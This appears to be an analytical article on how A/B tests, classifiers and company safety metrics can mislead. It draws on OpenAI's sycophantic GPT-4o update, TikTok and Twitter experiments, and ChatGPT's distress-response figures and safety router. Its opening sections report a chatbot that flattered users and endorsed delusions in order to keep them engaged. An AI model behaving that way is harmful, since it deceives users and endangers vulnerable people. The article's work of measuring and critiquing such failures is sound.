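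According to the investigation, OpenAI engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In A/B tests of those, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that people preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's own explanation refers to daily return only as "usage patterns". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter people and to keep conversations going.

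The reporting also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI wrote that the restored version gave more balanced responses, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of those updates.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had roughly a hundred or more signals to check and that nearly all of them looked good. Lambert also rejects the suspicion that the company wanted a flattering model, arguing that the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies are not thinking about user retention. That may be true of the trainers, since the tone team objected, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found that the product team was watching retention closely.

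After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat bad model behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that listed goals including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

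### Measuring the wrong outcome

OpenAI needed to measure harm but measured approval. Companies can also choose an outcome that makes the feature look good. When TikTok announced its 60-minute limit, Keenan reported that an earlier prompt had helped increase the use of its screen-time tools by 234%. Axios' *TikTok expanding time limits on app* (2023) argued that companies should report whether people spend less time in the app. If few people used the tools before, use could more than triple with hardly any effect on the average time spent in the app.

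Critics can also pick the wrong outcome. TikTok's Restricted Mode is supposed to hide unsuitable videos, so it should be judged by what teenagers see, however long they watch. The Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), however, accuses TikTok of promoting Restricted Mode, among other features, while knowing that it has a negligible effect on platform use.

In *Evidence-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a paper by academics and people with experience inside platforms, Green, Gully and colleagues (2023) explain why companies favour outcomes such as clicks, shares and time spent on a page. Companies can observe these for huge numbers of people and feed the figures directly into automated A/B testing systems and executives' dashboards. Effects outside the app are harder to measure, and tracking people's offline lives to find them would raise privacy concerns. In a review of 223 studies of misinformation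 interventions, only one had tried to link an intervention to real-world behaviour.

Surveys can fill part of this gap. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a chatbot is good for people just because many of them return to it daily.

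### Tests that end too soon

Twitter's prompts apparently became less effective with repetition, although some people may have started reconsidering before they pressed "Reply". People cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Katsaros and colleagues found that people who went on to see five or more prompts had also cancelled 11% at the first, which suggests that the decline didn't occur just because more stubborn people saw more prompts.

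About half of the prompts in the experiment were the first that a user had received. If Twitter kept prompting users for years, nearly all of the prompts would be repeats, and the effect could well be smaller than 6.4%.

Short tests also miss harms that build up slowly. Some of the people who lost touch with reality while talking to ChatGPT were affected for weeks or months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI has not said how long its A/B test of the April update ran. A test of a week or two could show that people liked the model, but it would be unlikely to show how months of flattery would affect them.

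### Interference between users

Interference is common on social networks because one user's version of the product can affect everyone in that user's conversations.

Twitter's experiment produced direct evidence that the prompts changed the behaviour of people who never saw them. The researchers looked at how people outside the experiment answered the replies that had qualified for a prompt. Of the answers to people in the control group, 3.1% were offensive, compared with 2.9% of the answers to people who got prompts. Some of that benefit presumably reached the control group, whose members take part in the same conversations. If so, the control group sent fewer offensive replies than it would have on a Twitter without prompts, and the experiment understated the effect.

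Interference can also make a feature look better than it is. Suppose a filter hides abusive replies from half of a platform's teenagers. Some abusers get no reaction from them and turn to the other half, where the share who see abuse rises from 3.8% to 4.0%. If 3.0% of the filtered teenagers see abuse, the company will report a reduction of 1.0 percentage point. The real reduction is 0.8 points, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The other 0.2 points come from abuse that moved to the unfiltered half, and they disappear once everyone has the filter, because abusers then have no unfiltered teenagers to turn to.

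Companies can reduce the problem by assigning whole schools, towns or groups of friends to the same version. This makes the results less precise, because people in a group tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less new information.

### Recommenders that learn from the majority

A recommendation system learns from what people do with its recommendations. If a platform gives a new version to 5% of its users, the system keeps learning mostly from the other 95%. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, who work for the gaming platform Roblox, call the resulting distortion the algorithm adaptation effect. They define the bias as

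bias = τ(ρ) − τ*

where ρ is the share of users who have the new version and τ(ρ) is the treatment effect that the experiment measures at that share. The last term, τ*, is the effect of moving everyone to the new version and letting the whole system settle. If a new feed raises satisfaction by one point in a 5% test but would raise it by three points after a full launch, the bias is −2.

The bias usually favours the old version. The new one has to work with training data that the old one shaped. Creators have little reason to change what they make for 5% of their audience, and a video that only those users can easily discover may never become popular. At Roblox, a new thumbnail design made no significant difference in tests before each of its two launches, but analyses after both launches found an improvement. Changes to the ranking system also did better after launch than before it. Zheng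 and Zhao give no effect sizes and do not explain how they ruled out the effects of other changes made at the same time, a difficulty that also arose in Facebook's 2020 election study.

For a safety feature, it is harder to predict whether a test will understate or overstate the benefit. Suppose a platform stops promoting extreme-dieting videos to 5% of teenagers. Creators will keep making them for the other 95%. After a full launch, some creators might give up, which would mean the test understated the benefit. Others might disguise their videos to get past the new system, which would mean the test overstated it.

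TikTok's filter-bubble holdout had the opposite proportions, with about 90% of users on the safer feed. If the recommender learned from all users together, the safer version may have influenced the holdout group's feed too. Comparing the two groups would then understate the feature's effect.

The cleanest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, which is expensive. A cheaper one is to pause the rollout at 50% and see whether the effect has grown since the earlier stages.

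### Averages that hide a vulnerable minority

TikTok's 92-second reduction is an average, and very different changes in use could produce it. Every teenager might have stopped a minute and a half earlier each day, which would do little for any of them. Or 5% of teenagers might have cut their use by half an hour a day while the rest ignored the prompt, which would be a worthwhile result for that 5%. Kentucky's complaint does not include the breakdown.

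An average can hide harm in the same way. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised satisfaction by 1 point out of 100 for everyone else and lowered it by 50 points for this group, the average would still rise by 0.96 points. The group's satisfaction might not even fall, because people may be delighted with a chatbot that endorses their delusions. The group at risk may also be much larger. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are the most vulnerable to constant validation.

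Personalisation also makes testing harder. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Lambert points out that to test for this in advance, OpenAI would have to invent personas covering the whole range of normal use, which is close to impossible.

### How many users a rare harm requires

The obvious answer to a misleading average is to measure the harm itself, but rare harms require enormous experiments. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

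n = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of people who suffer the harm without the feature, and *d* is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. With *n* people per group, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (its significance level).

The 16 comes from those two percentages. The standard error of the difference between the groups is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To satisfy both conditions, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 to keep false alarms to 5% and 0.84 to reach 80% power. Solving for *n* gives about 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², and statisticians round it up to 16.

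For a filter that reduces the share of teenagers who see abuse from 4% to 3%, the rule gives 16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01², or about 6,100 people per group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 and a feature reduces it by 20%, the base rate is 0.0001 and the difference is 0.00002, so each group needs 16 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 0.00002², or about 4 million people.

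| Users harmed without the feature | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 16 million |

By this rule, Twitter's experiment, with about 109,500 people per group, could reliably detect a 20% fall only in harms that affect at least one in about 275 users. It was easily large enough to detect such a fall in rude replies, but far too small to detect one in rare outcomes such as serious threats that lead to violence.

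Only the platform can give half of 8 million people a different version of an app, because no university or regulator can recruit that many.

OpenAI had enough users to detect a 20% rise in a condition that affects 0.07% of them. It would have needed about 570,000 people per group, less than 0.1% of the 800 million who were using ChatGPT each week by late 2025. But when OpenAI tested the April update, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no case counts to compare between groups.

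### Choosing the best of many results

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a company tests 20 useless features, the chance that at least one of them appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same applies to one feature that a company checks against 20 different outcomes.

Researchers usually correct for running several tests by requiring stronger evidence from each, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Katsaros and colleagues tested four hypotheses, which lowers the threshold to 1.25%. The 6.4% fall in offensive replies still meets it easily. The finding about people outside the experiment does not, because chance alone would produce such a result about 2% of the time, so the evidence of interference at Twitter is only suggestive.

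A company that picks the version with the best test score will also tend to overestimate how good that version is. Suppose OpenAI had tested five equally good versions of GPT-4o and measured each one's satisfaction score with a standard error of half a point. The top version would, on average, have scored about 0.6 points above its true value by luck. A company can correct for this by testing that version again on new users.

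A second test would not have helped with HH, because users really did like it. If flattery raises the score, choosing the highest-scoring of several versions tends to select the most flattering one. The more versions a company tries, the more likely one is to score well for the wrong reason.

Outsiders rarely learn how many versions or features failed in a company's experiments. Green and colleagues compare this to the bias in academic journals, where studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Twitter published a successful result, and TikTok announced that one prompt had increased the use of its tools by 234%. TikTok's 92-second result for another prompt became public only because a state sued and then failed to redact its complaint properly.

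## How much of OpenAI's claimed improvement in ChatGPT's replies to people in distress can be checked?

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that replies falling short of the company's desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less common. The figures cover severe symptoms (such as psychosis and mania), suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance (an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out other people or obligations).

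The 65% to 80% reduction is OpenAI's own estimate from ordinary users' conversations, though readers could easily mistake it for the verdict of the more than 170 mental health experts credited at the start of the announcement. Clinicians who rated the new model's replies found smaller reductions, and an automated test mostly found larger ones.

| Fall in undesired replies | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
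|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 94% |
| Older model | GPT-5, August version | GPT-4o | GPT-5, August version |
| Conversations | Real ones that OpenAI's software picked out | Difficult ones | More than 1,000 per subject, chosen to be hard |
| Judge | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Language models |

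OpenAI reported the automated results as rates of compliance with its rules, so the falls in the last column need a calculation. On psychosis and mania, 27% of the August model's replies complied and 92% of the October model's did. The share that did not comply fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 65/73, or 89%. (The rise in compliance is also 65 percentage points, but that has nothing to do with the 65% in the first column.)

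If the production estimates and the clinicians' ratings measured the same thing, they would imply that the August model was worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Based on the clinicians' ratings, the October model gave 61 undesired replies about psychosis and mania for every 100 from GPT-4o. The production estimates put the October model's total 65% below the August model's, so the August model would have given about 174. The same calculation for emotional reliance gives 290. The August model may have been worse, but the mismatch could equally arise because the two measurements used different conversations and judges.

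### The clinicians' ratings

Only the clinicians' ratings come with both human judges and exact sample sizes. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,814 replies came from each model, how it picked the conversations, or whether the clinicians knew which model had written a reply. If each model wrote half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania, and the clinicians disliked 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% fall in disliked replies would run from about 23% to 51%, so the improvement would be real but its size quite uncertain.

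The clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply looks like. OpenAI reports that they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each marked 40% of replies as undesirable at random would agree 52% of the time. The midpoint of OpenAI's range, 74%, is a little under halfway between 52% and perfect agreement.

Disagreement of this kind does not by itself undermine the claim. Random rating errors can make the difference between two models look smaller than it is, so the true improvement may be larger than the clinicians measured. Bias towards the new model is more worrying. If that model had a recognisable style, such as always suggesting a helpline, clinicians who knew what OpenAI was aiming for might have rated its replies more generously.

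### The automated test

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detail on the automated test. (A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model.) It lists the same scores for psychosis and mania as the announcement, but describes them as the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, whereas the announcement describes them as the share that comply with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". The addendum's standard is easier to meet, because a reply can be poor without breaking any rule.

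The self-harm scores OpenAI announced don't match those in the addendum. OpenAI announced a rise from 77% to 91%. The addendum has two self-harm tests, on which the scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. The mismatch may have a simple explanation, such as a different set of conversations, but OpenAI does not give one.

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Hard cases are useful because a test that every model passes cannot measure progress. But choosing them this way favours the newer model, because they test the August model's weak points and would largely miss any new weaknesses in the October model.

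The company also used the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model learned what OpenAI tried to teach it, but not that those lessons help people in distress. Thumbs-up ratings had similarly turned out to be a poor guide to whether the April update was good for users.

### What is missing from the production estimate

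The production estimate comes closest to what the public wants to know, because it concerns real people. It is also the hardest to check.

OpenAI mentions no control group. It compares replies in recent traffic with those from the August version of the model. In between, it also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so the model's share is unknown. The users may have changed as well, since many students were on holiday in August and back in class by October.

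There are no raw counts either. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts that at 1.2 million people. If 10% of them used to get a bad reply in a given week, a 65% cut would bring the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If only 1% did, the same cut would bring it from 12,000 to 4,200, which would also fit the announcement.

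It is also unclear how serious the failures were. OpenAI counts replies that "do not fully comply" with its taxonomies, and it has published only a summary of those taxonomies and a few example replies. A reply that doesn't mention a friend or a doctor might count the same as one that affirms the delusion of someone in a psychotic episode. The 65% fall would exaggerate the benefit if it came mostly from minor lapses, and understate it if the worst replies decreased fastest.

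### Searching for one message in ten thousand

To measure ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, OpenAI first has to find their messages using a classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose the classifier catches 80 of those 100 messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,080 messages it flags, only 80, or about 7%, are flagged correctly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives. It does not publish the classifier's error rates.

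A small change in such a classifier can look like a change in safety. Suppose ChatGPT replies badly to 24 of the 80 real cases and well to all 1,000 false alarms. The recorded rate of bad replies is 24 out of 1,080, or 2.2%. Engineers then adjust the classifier, and it wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary messages instead of 0.1%. The number of flagged messages rises to about 3,080, and the same 24 bad replies make up 0.8% of them. The recorded rate has fallen by 65%, although ChatGPT's replies to the real cases have not improved.

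Counting bad replies per million messages would avoid that error but not others. If a new classifier detected 60 real cases instead of 80, the count would drop from 24 to about 18, and the problem would appear a quarter smaller.

There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI. If OpenAI ran one fixed classifier over conversations with both models, most of the error would cancel out, but it has not said whether it did. Even a fixed classifier could give misleading results if it reads whole conversations, because the model being tested wrote half of each one. A model that calms people down might leave fewer alarming messages to flag, and those that remained would be the hardest cases, which would make the safer model look worse than it was.

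Researchers outside the company have published the kind of detail about their classifier that OpenAI left out. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They first compared its output with human judgments of 370 conversations. It flagged 87% of the conversations about mental health and 5% of the others. These error rates are tolerable for a common subject but far too high for a rare one. If a million messages included 100 real cases, a classifier with these rates would correctly flag 87 messages and wrongly flag about 50,000.

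McBain and colleagues also show that the measured share of conversations about mental health depends heavily on the definition. The share was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on the subject. If OpenAI widened its definition of distress between two measurements, the second would include many milder conversations that are easier to answer well.

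### The same models with different scores

In the October announcement, OpenAI warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". The first example came two weeks later, when it released GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes new scores for the August and October models on tests with the same names as before. On the test of replies about self-harm intent, the October report had shown a failure rate of 12.6% for the August model and 6.7% for the October model. In the November report, both models failed 10.7% of the time, so the improvement had disappeared. On emotional reliance, the August model's score rose from 50.7% in the October report to 68.8% in the November one.

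The larger improvements appear in both sets of scores. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by about 90% according to the October scores and 93% according to the November ones. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise its tests, but outsiders can't judge the revisions without seeing them. In his blog post *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, named after OpenAI's document, the software developer Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

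In the same document, OpenAI said that it measures undesired replies during A/B tests, which do have a control group. It gave only the direction of the results, saying they had "wide error bars" because such replies are extremely rare and the tests fairly small. On the automated mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October model (11.7% against 5.6%), but the A/B test suggested a slight improvement.

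The two methods gave conflicting results again in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports tests in which software plays a user in distress and adapts to the model's replies. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users.

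How reassuring that is depends on the size of the experiments, which OpenAI does not give. If 3 users in 100,000 got a bad reply about self-harm in a given week, detecting a 50% rise would take about 2.1 million users per version, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. OpenAI has enough users for that, but if its tests were much smaller, they could have missed a substantial increase.

The automated test may also exaggerate the problem, because it is deliberately hard and examines the model without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to investigate differences between automated and real-world results in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and repeated the promise in the August card. Scores also changed between the two cards. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on the simulated self-harm conversations in the May card, slightly below GPT-5.3 Instant. In the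 August card its score was 83.9%, slightly above GPT-5.3 Instant's.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note about it, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. A question that seems harmless by itself may call for more care if the same person was talking about suicide the day before. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to detect warning signs that build up within one conversation.

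According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

These percentages cannot be compared with those of October 2025, because they appear to be gains in good replies, while the earlier ones were cuts in bad replies. The same percentage gain in good replies can remove very different shares of the bad ones. For example, a rise in good replies from 60% to 90% is a 50% improvement and removes three-quarters of the bad replies, while a rise from 20% to 30% is also a 50% improvement but removes only an eighth.

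OpenAI gives no starting rates, but its claimed 50% improvement limits what they could have been. If the rate of safe replies rose by half, the old rate was at most 67%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. At least a third of the replies in that test therefore fell short before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, at least half did. These failure rates are less flattering than "improved by 50%", but the test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

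The company also graded the notes themselves, but it does not say who or what did the grading. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a trivial error, or that five in six were perfect and the rest were completely wrong. The difference matters because if a note wrongly describes someone as suicidal, ChatGPT may then treat that person's ordinary questions as warning signs.

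### Critics and defenders

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded to the October figures in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He called the figures a small step but objected that, without historical comparisons, they couldn't show whether things had improved. He proposed regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data.

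The objection applies only partly to the claim about replies, because OpenAI did compare its new model with older ones. It is stronger against the estimates of how many users are in distress. OpenAI published these for a single period and gave none for the spring of 2025, when the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use. Estimates for several periods would still need careful reading, since a rise could mean that more people in distress were turning to the chatbot because it had become more helpful.

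Three former US consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), argued that OpenAI had not explained its method or why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They also objected that the company had not committed to regular updates, and called for consistent measures over time instead of one-time results based on metrics it had chosen itself.

They also questioned whether the clinicians were independent of OpenAI and whether they had helped with training or only judged the results. Georgetown Law thought the clinicians had probably joined only at the end, but OpenAI lists writing ideal replies among their tasks, which suggests an earlier role. That work may have improved the model, but if the same clinicians also judged the results, it makes them less suitable as judges.

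OpenAI deserves credit for what it published, since it could have published nothing. Platformer welcomed the research for giving some sense of the scale of the problem. In HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, the law professor Robin Feldman credited the company for sharing statistics but doubted that people at risk would be able to heed warnings on a screen. Some of the disclosures were plainly against OpenAI's interest. For example, readers could multiply the 0.15% figure by 800 million users to get a headline number of 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported disagreements among its clinicians, its classifier's false alarms and, in later system cards, results that had got worse.

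Companies may learn to disclose less if critics respond harshly to partial disclosure. But OpenAI could publish much of what the critics asked for with little effort and without exposing private conversations: before-and-after rates, sample sizes, error rates and the grading rules. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year. The 2026 system cards contain new test scores but no new estimate of how often ChatGPT replies badly to real people in distress. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Repeating the October 2025 measurements in that report, with the same definitions, would address some of the criticism.

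### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test whether newer models behave better with their own conversations. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, did so in August 2026 with more than 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but it doesn't establish that the improvement was 65% or 80%. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, where they may behave differently than they did in ChatGPT.

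Other outside testers, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, look for remaining failures. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist role-played patients and still received dangerous advice from the free version of ChatGPT. A few role-plays can prove that such replies occur, but not how often. For larger tests, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that the company released in September 2026. Neither of these is the private test that OpenAI's reported rise from 27% to 92% is based on.

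| Statement | Can an outsider check it? | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models handle simulated crises better than GPT-4o | Yes | Developer access to the models, and Transluce's published conversations or new ones |
| A model achieves a given score on MentalHealthBench | Yes | The open test and access to the model |
| Undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in production traffic | Only with company data | Conversations from both periods, the classifier and its error rates, and the full grading rules |
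| Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o | Only with company data | The 1,814 replies, for other clinicians to rate without knowing which model wrote them |
| Compliance on psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92% | Only with company data | The test conversations, the grading model and both versions of GPT-5 |
| 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Only with company data | A sample of messages, including ones the classifier did not flag |
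| Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies from GPT-5.6 | Only with company data | The number of users and bad replies in each group |
| Safe-response performance "improved by 50%" | Not as worded | A definition of the measure, and the rates before and after |
| Safety summaries are "generally accurate" | Not as worded | The scoring scale, and a threshold for calling a note accurate |
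| Replies in everyday chats remained "broadly comparable" | Not as worded | A measure of quality, and the largest drop that would still count as comparable |

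## Can an outsider tell which version of a product a user is getting?

Anyone checking a claim about ChatGPT's replies first has to know which model wrote them. Paying users can pick a model from a menu, but in September 2025 some discovered that a different model was answering some of their messages.

### ChatGPT's safety router

ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses which model answers. It sent harder questions to slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would "soon" also use the router for some sensitive conversations. For example, if its system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model would answer, whichever model the user had picked.

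On 27 September, a user posted evidence on X that the switching had begun. The next day, Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Anyone using ChatGPT in a web browser can open the browser's developer tools and read the data OpenAI's servers send with each reply. That data included the name of the responding model. For some messages to GPT-5, the name was "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had never mentioned.

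Lex, a pseudonymous author, argues that the router reacted to affection and to talk about the chatbot's persona as well as to distress. GPT-5 answered when the user wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using their name for the chatbot. Lex calls this an A/B test, but nobody assigned the messages at random, and earlier parts of the conversation may have influenced the router. The exchanges are good evidence that the router sometimes reacted to harmless messages, but they can't show how often it did so for other people.

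Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system". According to his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the router works message by message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". Few readers of OpenAI's earlier plan would have expected a compliment to trigger the router. But the plan had given "acute distress" only as an example of a sensitive conversation, so the two descriptions are closer than they look, although The Decoder treats the new one as an extension of the plan.

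OpenAI had therefore disclosed that a router was coming, that it would override the user's choice, and what one of its triggers was. It had not disclosed the test's start date, the share of users included, the other triggers, or the separate safety model. Nothing in the app marked a switched reply. Nield points out in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the router off either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September mention new colours and icons for projects but not the start of the router test.

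The first entry about the router is dated 3 October, the day of OpenAI's update for people in distress. OpenAI said it would now send sensitive messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead of a slower reasoning model, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. On 11 December, it stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reports that sensitive questions no longer went to a reasoning model either, though OpenAI had announced most of that change in October. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT.

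OpenAI has been more open about a later router in Codex, its coding tool. *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, explains that the company reroutes requests that look like possible cyberattacks from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. It acknowledges that the system sometimes flags legitimate work and tells users how to report mistakes. The logs name the model that responded, and OpenAI was adding a notice to the product itself, but the notice reached some versions of Codex before others. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes a user who noticed on 12 February 2026 that Codex had become slower and felt different, and who found GPT-5.2 in the logs.

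### Release notes, labels and asking the chatbot

Release notes are the easiest place to look for a change, but they mostly cover launches. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send requests directly to a model. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety.

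Release notes can also appear well after the change they describe. In an entry dated 4 February 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on 10 January the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question. It also accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting, which people choose for longer thinking, and restored it 25 days later. OpenAI says it bases such adjustments on "ongoing experiments".

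Users can rarely tell from a release note, even a prompt and accurate one, whether they have the feature. OpenAI, for example, describes many features as "rolling out gradually". Its age-prediction system, released in January 2026, is an exception, because users can check whether OpenAI has applied its safeguards for teenagers to their account.

People who inspect an app's code can sometimes find a feature before its release, because its name and feature flag may already be on users' phones. This proves that somebody built the feature, but not that any user has it. Network traffic can reveal more, because it may include a label identifying the version a user is getting, or even the version behind a single reply, as it did with the safety router.

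But the company writes those labels and can rename or remove them. If it makes a change entirely on its own servers, the user's device may receive no trace of it. A label may also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had repeatedly replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, listing the changes in its release notes. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests.

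Asking the chatbot is even less reliable. A model can often give its name only because the company has put it in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from three other developers that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually repeated the claim. When the researchers asked models about technical details such as their size, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

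OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would correctly tell users which model they are using when they ask. But its router chooses a model for each message, including the one that asks this question. If a user asks after a distressing exchange, the router may have already switched back to the ordinary model. ChatGPT would then accurately name that model, and the user could wrongly conclude that it wrote the earlier reply.

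### Comparing samples of replies

Outsiders can also compare the text of the replies instead of relying on labels. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two samples of replies come from the same model. An auditor sends 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to a commercial service that claims to offer it, and collects a sample of 250 replies from each, an average of 10 per prompt.

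Software then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the samples is

distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S(A, A) is the average similarity of two replies from sample A, and S(A, B) is the average similarity of one reply from each sample. If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same sample match at 20% of positions, but replies from different samples match at only 15%. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.30, or 0.10.

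Chance alone produces some distance between the two sets of replies. To find out how much, the auditor can shuffle all 500 replies into two random piles, measure the distance between the piles, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. The test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when the models are the same.

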